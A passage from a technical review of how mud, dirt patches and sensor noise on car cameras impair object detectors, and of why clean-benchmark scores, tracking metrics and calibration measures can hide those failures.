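So the same smear can look dark in a shaded street and bright against a low sun. A test that always renders the dirt as black misses the second case. Bright dirt can also degrade the image more than M alone would indicate, because it may push pixels to full brightness, where clipping erases the scene behind it.

Thin dirt lowers the contrast of the scene but preserves its detail. Gu and colleagues recovered such scenes by subtracting the scattered light and dividing by 1 − M, with an average error of 0.44% in a simulated picture. But the division also amplifies sensor noise, by a factor of ten where M is 0.9. Where M is 1, no light from the scene reaches the sensor, so the method can't recover it.

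They think dirt on a lens rarely blocks any part of the view completely, because the dirt is so far out of focus. However, they used a Canon photographic camera, whose lens probably had a much wider aperture than the few millimetres assumed here for a car camera. With a narrower aperture, a smaller lump can black out part of the view.

### What a black rectangle stands for

Many tests draw a sharp black rectangle on the image. In the formula, the occluder is then 0 and M jumps from 0 to 1 at the rectangle's edge. The table compares this with real faults.

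| Real fault | What M looks like | How well a black rectangle fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost block of image data | 1 inside, 0 outside, sharp edge | Exactly, if the missing pixels are black |
| Debris on the image sensor | A small spot with a fairly sharp edge | Roughly |
| Black tape or thick mud on the lens | A core of 1 with a wide, soft edge | Well in the core, badly at the edge |
| Single speck of dust on the lens | A wide disc with low values | Badly |
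| Film of dust | Below 1 over a large area | Badly |
| Water drops | Low, but the drops bend the light | Badly |

The rectangle is therefore a good test of what happens when information is missing, but it doesn't closely resemble most dirt. Its hard edges also form a strong pattern, and a detector may react to them differently than it would to blurred mud.

### From a covered region to a missed object

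If the dark core covers a whole pedestrian, the detector has no evidence for a bounding box, so lowering the confidence threshold does not help.

More often, the patch covers part of an object. Research on scene occlusion is the best guide to how much of an object a detector needs to see. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) collected 724 images containing 820 pedestrians, some behind real obstacles and others behind shapes pasted onto the picture. They measured how much of each body's surface was hidden, from 0 to 99%, and ran seven then-popular detectors. Detection rates generally began to fall markedly once more than half the body was hidden, though for one detector, RetinaNet, the decline began at 30%. They also tested three of the detectors separately on pedestrians whose heads were visible and those whose heads were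 hidden, and performance declined in both groups.

The counts depend on whether they include low-scoring boxes. For one partly hidden pedestrian, the detector Faster R-CNN produced a correct box, scored at 0.88, and three false boxes. SSD, a faster design, produced a correct box, scored at 0.22, and 83 false boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, a car using SSD would miss this pedestrian. SSD and a smaller version of it found the most heavily hidden pedestrians, but produced about 100 times as many false boxes as Faster R-CNN.

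Published figures for "heavy" occlusion are hard to compare because the term means that 35–75% of an object is hidden in one common street-image dataset, 35–80% in a second and more than 80% in a third.

A patch on the lens hides part of a person's body just as a parked van does, so half the body is a reasonable rough limit for mud too. But the patch can also cover the road, the kerb and the shadow around the person, and detectors use these surroundings. In the experiments described earlier, detectors stopped finding many objects when only the background changed. A patch beside a pedestrian could therefore plausibly cause a miss, but no measurement seems to isolate this effect for a dirty lens.

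A patch can also displace the box. If mud hides 35% of a car's area and the detector draws its box around only the visible part, the IoU with the true box is 0.65. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars, so the car counts as missed and the box as a false alarm. Some datasets reduce this problem by labelling the estimated full outline of a partly hidden person, so a detector trained on them can learn to estimate the hidden part.

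A displaced box is dangerous, even if it counts as a correct detection, when the car estimates distance from the point where the box meets the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a pedestrian stands 15 m away. If mud hides the lowest 0.5 m of the pedestrian's legs and the box ends there, the bottom of the box lines up with a point on the road 22.5 m away, so the car would place the pedestrian 7.5 m too far away.

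### Missing boxes and false boxes

In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) drew occlusions over 10–30% of each of 500 street images. Equal shares of the images had a square in the centre, a band from the top, a band from the bottom, a square placed elsewhere, or scattered spots. Choudhry and Das then compared the boxes that the detector YOLOv8l produced on the occluded images with those it produced on the clean originals. Of the objects it had detected in the originals, YOLOv8l found 1,346 again and missed 949. It also produced 193 boxes without a counterpart. Average recall per image was 0.588.

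The occlusions caused about five misses for every extra box. The 193 extra boxes could be detections triggered by the edges of the patch, boxes that had shifted too far to match, or real objects that the detector had missed in the clean image. A shifted box produces one extra box and one miss, so unless some boxes had merged several objects, shifting explains at most 193 of the 949 misses, and at least 756 objects (80% of the misses) lost their boxes entirely.

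The position of the patch matters as well as its size. In one street scene, YOLOv8l found 14 objects in the clean image and 14 with a band across the bottom, but only 8 with a square in the centre. With the central square, the average score of its boxes rose from 0.63 to 0.66, because missed objects have no scores to include in the average. A monitor that tracked only the average score would have recorded a slight improvement. These results come from a single scene, so they don't establish how common the effect is.

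The drawn shapes may be harsher than real dirt. When Choudhry and Das instead used 75 outlines of real marks on windscreens and lenses, recall was 0.790. But they did not match the two sets by covered area, so the difference may be due to size as much as shape.

They also tried filling in the covered region. When the image generator Stable Diffusion filled the large patches with plausible street scenes, recall was 0.339 and the number of extra boxes rose to 566 in 400 images. LaMa, a simpler filling method, reached a recall of 0.667. Copying the missing pixels from the clean original reached 0.967, but a moving car has no such original. To imitate an earlier frame that no longer lines up, the researchers shifted the copied pixels. Recall fell to 0.802 with a 2-pixel shift and to 0.595 with a 20-pixel shift. Filling in a patch therefore helps mainly when the camera recorded the same view a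 moment before.

### A stop sign behind an ambulance

Newer detectors still have trouble with partly hidden objects. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tests five of them, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, as a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). At that speed the car needs 25.55 m to stop on a dry road. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the detectors' average score at that distance was close to zero. It passed the study's threshold of 0.75 only about 0.9 seconds later, when the car was less than 13.55 m from the sign.

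The researchers repeated the test with a real car and a person standing in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average score was still near zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and reached 0.75 at about 13 m. All five detectors gave scores near zero, so comparing them would not have revealed the failure. At 10 miles per hour, the average first rose above 0.75 at about 28 m. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. These were only two drives, and both tested detection of a sign, which has fewer distinct parts than a person. However, they confirm that a partial view can delay detection until it is too late for the car to stop.

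As the car in these tests moved forward, more of the sign came into view from behind the obstacle. Mud on the lens moves with the car, so driving closer uncovers an object only if the object shifts out from behind the mud in the image or becomes larger than the patch.

### A pedestrian on a collision course

The objects that move least within the image are the ones the car is about to hit. Suppose a car drives straight at constant speed v, and a pedestrian crosses its path at right angles at constant speed u. If they will collide in t seconds, the pedestrian is now a distance vt ahead of the car and a distance ut to the side of its path. The angle θ between the car's direction of travel and the line to the pedestrian is given by

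tan θ = ut / vt = u / v.

The time t cancels out, so the angle stays the same until the collision. For a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the angle is 5.8 degrees. Sailors use the same geometry when they treat an approaching ship on a constant bearing as a collision risk.

A pedestrian standing on the kerb, 3 m to the side of the car's path, is 4.3 degrees off the direction of travel at a distance of 40 m and 8.5 degrees off at 20 m, so their image soon moves out from behind a small patch on the lens. The image of a pedestrian on a collision course stays behind the patch as it grows.

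A square patch 5 degrees wide, with M at 1 and centred on a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, extends 2.5 degrees from its centre in each direction. As the car approaches, the pedestrian's head and feet start to show when half the height fills that angle, at 0.85 / tan 2.5° ≈ 19 m. The sides start to show at 0.25 / tan 2.5° ≈ 6 m. The table shows the approach at 50 km/h.

| Distance | Time to collision | Visible part of the pedestrian |
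|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.9 s | None |
| 27 m | 1.9 s | None |
| 19 m | 1.4 s | Head and feet start to show |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | About half the height |
| 6 m | 0.4 s | About 70% of the height, and the sides start to show |

The stop-sign study's formula gives a stopping distance of about 27 m at this speed, assuming a one-second reaction time and good grip. The patch therefore still hides the pedestrian completely when the car passes the last point at which it could stop in time. Even if the detector responded as soon as the head and feet started to show, at 19 m, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. If the detector needed to see half the body, as the results of Gilroy and colleagues suggest many do, the car would hit the pedestrian before it started braking.

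The example assumes a camera at the height of the pedestrian's middle, 0.85 m. If the camera were 1.4 m above the road, with the patch centred on the horizon, the feet would come into view sooner, at 32 m. At 27 m, though, only about the lowest 20 cm of the legs would show, and at least half of the pedestrian's height would stay hidden until about 13 m. Braking, steering or a change in the pedestrian's pace would shift the angle and might bring the pedestrian into view. A second camera covering the same direction would solve the problem, as would lidar. Memory of earlier frames would help only if the pedestrian had been visible before, and this patch hides the pedestrian at every distance beyond 19 m.

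The patch covers only about 1.2% of the image in a camera with a 60-by-35-degree field of view. Its effect would be small when averaged over all the objects in a test set.

### Small blemishes from the factory

*Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shows how small that average effect can be. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, some of whom work for the car-camera maker Valeo, simulated dust trapped on the image sensor during manufacture. They wanted to know how large a blemish must be before the factory should scrap a camera.

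Their simulated blemish darkens each pixel by a share

f = Q · exp(−(r² / 2)^P),

where r is the scaled distance from the centre of the blemish. Q is the darkening at the centre, and P sets the edge. With P = 1 the blemish fades out like a bell curve, while a high P gives a flat spot with a sharp edge. The tests used values of Q from 0.1 to 0.9 and diameters from 5 to 50 pixels, on street images of 1,280 × 720 pixels. At Q = 0.9 a tenth of the light still gets through, so even the strongest blemish falls short of solid occlusion.

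The researchers fine-tuned the detector YOLOv5m on clean images only, and it missed 31% of the cars in clean test images. They then put a blemish on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference, but the most damaging blemishes raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points, which the researchers translate into a rise from about 30% to 43% for cars. For the largest quarter of the objects, which are mostly the nearest, the rise was at most one percentage point.

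The rise of 12.8 points is modest given that a blemish 50 pixels wide covers almost 2,000 pixels and half of all the objects were smaller than 811 pixels. The tenth of the light that still got through may have been enough for the detector to find some of them. The detector had probably also missed many of the small objects in the clean images, and those misses would not add to the rise.

Random placement did far less harm. When blemishes with Q = 0.9 covered 1% of the image, the share of missed objects rose by between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points over ten trials. The blemishes mostly landed on large objects, which they hardly affected. This is reassuring about scattered dust on a sensor, but it is not evidence about a single patch of the same total area, which could hide a pedestrian completely. The study also used separate images, so it could not test what happens when a pedestrian stays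 behind the same spot from frame to frame.

### Dirt on the cameras of nuScenes

For larger obstructions, the most useful recent resource is Occluded nuScenes, which Kumar, Brophy and colleagues published in *Descriptor* in October 2025. It is based on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Occluded nuScenes alters the camera images to show four faults: dirt, water, scratches and a haze-like soiling. It also includes scripts for degrading the radar and lidar data.

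The dirt comes closest to solid occlusion. A program divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, places randomly rotated and scaled patches in it, and makes the patches stronger over bright areas. Kumar and colleagues measured how much each fault changes the image using structural similarity, which is 1 for two identical pictures. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels of severity, and water by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. The haze-like soiling lowered it by only 0.074. The dataset classes all of these as "occlusion", although the strongest dirt erases most of the picture and the soiling leaves it almost intact.

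They also tested three driving networks on altered data. SimpleBEV, which marks the area that vehicles occupy, fell from an IoU of 47.4 to 34.3. BEVCar, which maps the surroundings, fell from 70.9 to 60.1. BEVFusion, which detects objects, fell from an mAP of 56.6 to 48.6. Each network has only one result for all the faults combined, so the comparison shows that obstructions do harm but not how much of it is due to opaque dirt.

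The patterns for dirt and water come from *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (Baris, Li and colleagues, 2025), which combined obstructions with video compression. Retraining on these images improved detection by up to 35%. But when the obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels in a compressed image, performance still dropped by up to 90% after retraining. This fits the idea that retraining can help a detector use dimmed information but can't restore missing information.

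### What lidar adds

A lidar has its own window, so mud on a camera does not block the lidar's view of a pedestrian. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion for 3D Object Detection*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (November 2025) measured how much this helps. BEVFusion converts camera images and lidar points into a shared bird's-eye-view map and detects objects there. They tested it on nuScenes with cameras only, with lidar only and with both, without retraining it for the faults. The table gives the mAP in per cent.

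| Sensors in use | All clean | Cameras obstructed | 90% of lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Obstructing the cameras lowered the combined system's score by 2.8 points, or 4.1%, while obstructing the lidar lowered it by 26.8%. At first sight, only a covered lidar seems to be a serious problem.

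The two faults were not equally severe, though. The lidar fault removed 90% of the points at random. The camera fault blurred the image inside outlines of real dirt taken from another dataset, WoodScape. This type of soiling had the smallest effect on the images in Occluded nuScenes, and it resembles fog on the lens much more than mud. With only 30% of the lidar points removed, the combined system lost 1.8%, less than it lost from the blurred cameras. With 60% removed, it lost 6.7%. The ranking of the two sensors therefore depends on how severe a fault is chosen for each.

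A fairer comparison uses the clean results, where BEVFusion scored 64.7 with lidar alone and 35.6 with cameras alone. Removing the cameras therefore lowers the score by 5.5%, and removing the lidar lowers it by 48%. This supports the conclusion that the network depends mainly on lidar. It also explains why the loss of 4.1% was so small, since the cameras had added only 3.8 points. A network trained only with working cameras might still lose more than 5.5% if mud covered them, because it has not learned to ignore a black image. On Occluded nuScenes, BEVFusion lost 14.1%.

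The mAP also doesn't measure some tasks that only cameras can do. The nuScenes detection classes include cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not traffic lights. A lidar can measure a traffic light's shape and position but cannot detect whether it is red, so a car with a covered camera could score well on this benchmark and still drive through a red light.

A car that relies on cameras alone has no second sensor to make up for a covered lens. With the same blurred patches, the camera-only version of BEVFusion lost 41.3% of its score, ten times the relative loss of the combined system. That figure probably understates the effect of thick mud, since a blurred region still contains the scene's colours and rough shapes.

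## Why a good score on clean images does not reveal these faults

Kumar and colleagues could measure BEVFusion's losses because they deliberately degraded the sensor data. Most published scores come from a clean benchmark, a test set of unaltered images from working cameras. Many of these benchmarks come from real drives, so they can include an occasional dirty lens and plenty of dark, grainy frames, but these may barely change the overall score.

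### One frame in a thousand

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the objects on clean frames and 30% on faulty ones. One frame in a thousand is faulty, and every frame contains the same number of objects. The overall recall is

0.999 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.8994.

Without any faulty frames it would be 0.9000. If the detector found nothing at all on the faulty frames, it would still be 0.8991.

The statistical uncertainty of a test is larger than differences this small. KITTI has 80,256 labelled objects, divided between training and test sets of nearly equal size, according to its official scoring page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. If about 40,000 of them are in the test images, a measured recall of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40,000) = 0.0015, more than twice the loss of 0.0006. This calculation treats the objects as independent, but objects in the same frame share the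 same light and street, so the true uncertainty is larger.

On the road, the faulty frames may all be consecutive. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 in an hour. If one in a thousand is faulty, that makes 108 frames, or 3.6 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 50 m in that time, nearly twice its stopping distance of about 27 m.

Clustering also affects what gets into the benchmark, because mud can stay on a lens for a whole drive. The number of separate drives therefore matters more than the number of frames. The 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* come from 84 recordings (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). If one drive in a thousand has mud on a camera, the chance that at least one of 84 drives does is 1 − 0.999⁸⁴, or about 8%. Most datasets of this size would therefore contain no muddy lens. If one drive did have mud on a camera, it would supply about 12 of the 1,000 scenes,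 and overall recall would fall by about 0.007.

Rarity does less to explain why a good score hides failures caused by noise, because night driving is common. If a tenth of the frames were noisy enough to cut recall from 0.90 to 0.30, overall recall would fall to 0.84, a drop anybody would notice. Identifying noise as the cause would still require scoring the noisy frames separately.

### What the cameras recorded

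The people who build a dataset choose when to drive and which frames to keep. For KITTI, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues (2013), in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded six hours of traffic from a VW station wagon. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, describe the cameras on its roof, which took ten frames a second in the city, on country roads and on highways. To pick images for object detection, a program started with an empty set X and repeatedly added the image x with the highest value of

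α · noc(x) + (1/C) · Σ H_c(X ∪ x).

Here noc(x) is the number of non-occluded objects in the image, C is the number of object classes, and α sets the weight of the first term. H_c is the entropy of the directions that objects of class c face, and it is high when they face many different ways. The rule therefore favours frames with many objects in plain view. If annotators treat mud like any other obstruction, a muddy frame has fewer non-occluded objects, so the rule is less likely to select it. KITTI also has no night or rain scenes, according to a comparison by Caesar and colleagues.

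For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues hand-picked 1,000 "interesting" 20-second scenes from 15 hours of driving in two Renault cars. They looked for dense traffic, rare objects such as ambulances, jaywalkers and difficult manoeuvres, along with some variety of weather and light. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled frames, and 11.6% were taken at night. The team also recalibrated its sensors about twice a week, so it would probably have noticed a badly dirty or failing camera fairly soon.

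*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. That version has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, mostly from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Of the 798 training scenes, 646 show daytime, 79 night and 73 dawn. The paper leaves more varied weather to future work. Waymo has since enlarged the dataset to 2,030 segments with 390,000 frames.

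nuScenes and Waymo contain real sensor noise, since cameras produce it at night. nuScenes also includes some real obstruction, since its rainy scenes include any with raindrops on the windshield, even if the rain had stopped. Caesar and colleagues scored three detectors separately on night and rainy scenes. The table gives the change in mAP relative to the whole validation set.

| Detector | Sensor | Rain | Night |
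|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | Cameras | −10% | −55% |
| MonoDIS | Cameras | +3% | −58% |
| PointPillars | Lidar | −6% | −36% |

Detectors trained on wet scenes seem to cope with them, and MonoDIS even did slightly better in rain. These results are a fair argument for ordinary benchmarks, but we can infer little about mud from them because raindrops let most of the light through.

At night, both camera detectors lost more than half their score, even though night scenes were equally common in the training and test data. Noise is only one possible reason. Caesar and colleagues add that night scenes contain very few objects and that poorly visible objects are harder to label. The small number of objects also means that poor performance at night has little effect on the overall score, because AP pools objects rather than frames, and a frame with two cars therefore has a tenth of the weight of a frame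 with twenty.

### Which objects count

A benchmark also needs rules about which labelled objects a detector must find. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* defines three levels of difficulty for KITTI. Truncation is the share of an object that lies outside the image.

| Level | Minimum height of the box | Maximum occlusion | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
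| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

KITTI ranks detectors by their scores at the moderate difficulty level and gives the hard level only for reference, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the objects in it. The test excludes pedestrians who are difficult to see or less than 25 pixels tall, which with KITTI's cameras means farther away than roughly 50 m. A detector loses these pedestrians first when the image gets noisy or a patch covers part of the view.

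In early 2026, ViKIENet had the highest AP for cars at the moderate level, 98.06%. Many of the leading methods use lidar as well as cameras, but DSGN++, which works from a pair of camera images, reached 95.70%. Both figures are for cars at least 25 pixels tall and at most partly occluded, in daylight and dry weather.

A detector's score depends on which objects it is tested on. The Waymo benchmark has two levels, and the second adds the harder objects to those of the first. A camera-based detector that Sun and colleagues trained as a baseline scored an AP of 63.7 on vehicles at the first level and 53.3 at the second.

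Solid occlusion can remove an object from the list of correct answers as well as from the detector's output. Waymo's annotators drew one set of boxes on the camera images, with a box for every visible object. If mud on a car's camera lens completely hides two of ten pedestrians, annotators following this method would draw boxes around only the other eight. A detector that finds all eight would have a recall of 8/8, or 100%, because the calculation leaves out the two hidden pedestrians.

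Labels from a second sensor avoid this problem. nuScenes labels an object if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so the two pedestrians behind the mud would count and recall would be 80%. Waymo's separate set of 3D labels also comes from lidar, but a blocked lidar causes a similar problem because Waymo's *3d detection* rules exclude every labelled box without a lidar point.

KITTI falls in between. Its annotators labelled objects in the lidar data but could also see the camera images, and they marked each object as visible, semi-occluded, fully occluded or truncated. If they had marked a pedestrian hidden by mud as fully occluded, that pedestrian would not have counted in the ranking.

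Such rules make sense because a detector cannot find what its camera did not record, and a test that penalized it for this would be a poor way to compare networks. But the resulting score measures only how well the network uses the image, and a car also depends on whether the image contains the pedestrian. This problem arises only when there is real dirt on the lens during recording. When researchers draw a patch on a clean image that already has labels, the labels still include the pedestrians hidden by the patch.

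### Forty misses in a row

Even when every miss counts, mAP does not depend on when the misses happened. For the Waymo benchmark, Sun and colleagues calculate AP over the whole range of recall instead of at KITTI's 40 levels, but they too pool the boxes from all frames, so shuffling the frames would not change the result.

In a hypothetical 20-second clip at ten frames a second, the same five pedestrians appear in all 200 frames, so there are 1,000 boxes to find. Detector A misses each pedestrian in eight separate frames, never twice in a row. Detector B misses only one pedestrian, in 40 consecutive frames. Neither produces false boxes. Both detectors have a precision of 1 up to their maximum recall of 960/1,000, so both have an AP of 96.

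Software that follows objects from frame to frame can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second, so A's misses are mostly harmless. But B loses a person for four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 m. A patch of mud in front of a pedestrian on a collision course produces a long gap like B's.

Tracking benchmarks follow each object over time, and one might expect them to penalise B more. The usual measure, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

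MOTA = 100 − 100 · Σ(misses + false alarms + mismatches) / Σ(labelled objects),

with both sums over all frames. A mismatch occurs when the tracker gives a known object a new identity. With the same 40 misses, the two detectors again score the same, unless the gaps cause mismatches. If the tracker assigned a new identity after every gap, A would have 40 mismatches and a MOTA of 92. B would have a single mismatch and a MOTA of 95.9. The more dangerous detector would get the better score.

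Caesar and colleagues noticed the problem and added a measure called longest gap duration to nuScenes. It records the longest time the tracker lost each object, since they reasoned that many short gaps may be more acceptable than missing something for several seconds. In the example, the average over the five pedestrians is 0.1 seconds for A and 0.8 seconds for B. This is an improvement, but because the measure is averaged over all objects, B's four-second gap would add only 0.0004 seconds in a test set with 10,000 of them. The maximum, or the number of gaps longer than two seconds, would be more useful for finding a fault.

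The gap measure and mAP can also rank detectors differently. Caesar and colleagues paired each of three detectors with the same tracking method, and the camera-based MonoDIS had the shortest gaps, even though its mAP was only 30.4, against 52.8 for the best lidar method. They suggest that camera-based methods may be less likely to miss an object for a long time, but this result is for working cameras.

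Averaging over classes hides differences too. MonoDIS and PointPillars have almost the same mAP, 30.4 and 30.5. But MonoDIS has an AP of 37.0 on pedestrians and 24.5 on bicycles, while PointPillars has 59.7 on pedestrians and 1.1 on bicycles. A camera fault that affected pedestrians much more than cars would be just as hard to see in the mean over ten classes.

If the test set is continuous video, researchers can still calculate gaps afterwards, because the detector's output contains the time and class of every miss. KITTI's detection images can't be used for this, because the selection program picked them one by one. The labelled frames of nuScenes are half a second apart, which is close enough to find a four-second gap.

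### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

A detector that does well on clean images may still be the better choice for bad ones. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the American dataset BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a dataset made at ETH Zurich. The table gives the mAP at a required IoU of 0.5.

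| Detector | Clear | Average of fog, rain, snow and night | Night only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.317 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 0.316 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0.256 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.278 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.104 |

The models rank almost the same in bad conditions as in clear weather. YOLO11m is first and DETR last in every column, and the only change is that Faster R-CNN overtakes YOLOv8n in bad conditions. The clear-weather scores would have been enough to choose between YOLO11m and YOLOv8n.

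But a ranking only helps to choose among detectors, and the best of these five lost 54% of its score at night. Its clear-weather score does not show that it would fall that far. The fall also varied by class. For YOLO11m, AP fell by 22% on cars, 35% on people and 91% on trucks, though the truck figure is based on only 22 trucks. The mAP weights all four classes equally, even though buses and trucks make up only 79 of the 2,908 labelled objects in the night images.

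The comparison also uses test images from a different dataset, with different cameras and streets, so weather may not account for the whole loss. Five detectors are too few to establish a general correlation, and none of the tests involved mud or noise added on its own. Still, the result is to be expected if better training and larger networks help in most conditions, and it would be wrong to dismiss clean accuracy.

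The correlation can fail among models that are almost equally accurate. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Their experiments included copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. These copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, which included corrupted images.

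The frequency experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest how this can happen. A network can score well on clean images using any mixture of fine detail and coarse shapes that gives the right answer. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that use different mixtures but get the same clean score, and the network that relied more on fine detail would lose more accuracy when noise covered that detail.

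For a car maker, this would mean that the results of a stress test apply to one trained network, not to its design. Engineers who retrain the detector for a software update would have to repeat the test even if the clean score stays the same.

The size of the effect in street-scene detectors is less clear. Testing this directly would require training one detector many times with different seeds and comparing the copies on faulty images. Mahin and colleagues trained each of their detectors with the same seed, so their results cannot separate the influence of design from the influence of chance. Faster R-CNN's lead of 0.0125 over YOLOv8n in bad conditions might disappear or grow with another seed.

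Underspecification also matters more for noise than for solid occlusion. Two copies of a detector may differ in how well they detect a pedestrian in a noisy image, or one who is only half visible. If a patch covers the whole pedestrian, every copy lacks the same information.

### A missing box has no score

One might hope that a detector's confidence would give the fault away even where accuracy figures do not. That depends on whether the scores are well calibrated, meaning that a box's score equals its chance of being correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct boxes:

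ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

|B_m| is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the number in all bins. The terms acc and conf stand for the share of correct boxes and the average score. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) for their five detectors. The three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and were slightly better calibrated in bad weather and at night than on clear images. YOLO11m's ECE fell from 0.0214 on clear images to 0.0144 at night, but its recall for people also fell, from 0.552 to 0.362. It missed about 530 of the 829 people in the night images.

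These results are consistent because N is the number of boxes, not the number of pedestrians. Suppose a clean street scene contains 100 pedestrians. A detector draws 80 boxes, each with a score of 0.75, and 60 of them are correct. Its recall is 0.60 and its ECE is zero. With heavy noise, it draws only 20 boxes, again scored 0.75, and 15 are correct. Recall drops to 0.15, but the ECE is still zero because the 85 missed pedestrians have no boxes and so are not counted in any bin.

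YOLO11m behaved much like this example. Its precision for people fell only slightly, from 0.753 on clear images to 0.739 at night. The boxes it still drew were about as trustworthy as before, but it drew too few.

A detector can have a low ECE even when the boxes a car would use are poorly calibrated. Mahin and colleagues do not state the minimum score for including a box in the calculation, and this minimum can greatly change the result. For example, 100 high-scoring boxes with an average calibration error of 0.20 are poorly calibrated. Adding 1,000 boxes with scores of 0.01, of which ten are correct, reduces the ECE of the whole set to 100 × 0.20 / 1,100 = 0.018, because the added boxes are perfectly calibrated, though useless. The YOLO figures may therefore understate the calibration error of boxes above a typical confidence threshold.

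The other two detectors had much larger calibration errors. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 on clear images to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. DETR had an mAP of only 0.28 even in clear weather, so its training may have gone badly, and its result is weak evidence about that type of detector. But the figures for Faster R-CNN suggest that good calibration cannot be assumed in bad conditions, even for the boxes a detector does report.

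Good calibration helps with false alarms. If a box has a reliable score of 0.3, the planner can give it less weight or wait for the next frame before braking. But when the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no box and no score, and lowering the threshold, as described earlier, would recover only some of the misses.

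## Test sets made of deliberately corrupted images

Clean benchmarks contain too few faulty frames to measure how much the faults impair detection, so researchers create faulty frames by altering every image in a labeled benchmark in a defined way. They then run the detector again on the altered images. Each kind of alteration is called a corruption, and its strength is set by a numbered severity level.

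### How such a test works

The test uses labelled images that the detector did not see in training. A program corrupts every image and saves a new folder of images for each combination of corruption and severity level. The original labels still apply because noise and patches don't change the objects' positions. The detector then runs on each folder with the same weights and thresholds as on the clean images, which gives one average precision (AP) score per folder.

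Many detectors shrink an image before processing it. If a program halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, it also halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Adding noise with a given σ before shrinking the image is therefore a weaker test than adding it afterwards.

Keeping the original labels after adding solid occlusion limits the score a detector can reach. If the occluding patch completely hides 50 of 1,000 labelled objects, a detector can't get a recall above 0.95 except by guessing. Counting those 50 separately shows how many of the misses were avoidable.

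Small losses are easier to detect when each corrupted image has a clean original. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects in the clean images and 880 in the corrupted ones. If researchers treat these as two unrelated tests, the difference of 0.02 in detection rate has a standard error of 0.014, so it could easily be chance. But if they match each object across the two versions, they may find that the detector lost 25 objects and gained 5. The net loss of 20 then has a standard error of √30 ≈ 5.5 objects, assuming the objects are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

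### Mean performance and the ratio to the clean score

A test with many corruptions produces a long list of scores. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, summarized such lists with two numbers that later work has often used. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is

mPC = (1 / N_c) Σ_c (1 / N_s) Σ_s P_{c,s},

where P_{c,s} is the detector's score, usually AP, for corruption c at severity s. N_c is the number of corruptions and N_s the number of severity levels. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

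rPC = mPC / P_clean.

The table shows a made-up detector with a clean AP of 0.60, tested on two corruptions at three levels each.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with σ = 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Patch over 10%, 20% and 30% of the image | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The detector's mean performance under corruption (mPC) is (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45, and its relative performance under corruption (rPC) is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%. Under the strongest noise, however, it keeps only 40% of its clean score.

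The ratio can also be higher for the weaker detector. A rival with a clean AP of 0.50 and an mPC of 0.40 has an rPC of 80%, but it still does worse on the corrupted images. mPC is more useful for choosing a detector, while rPC is better for estimating how far a clean score overstates performance under the tested faults.

### From ImageNet-C to driving scenes

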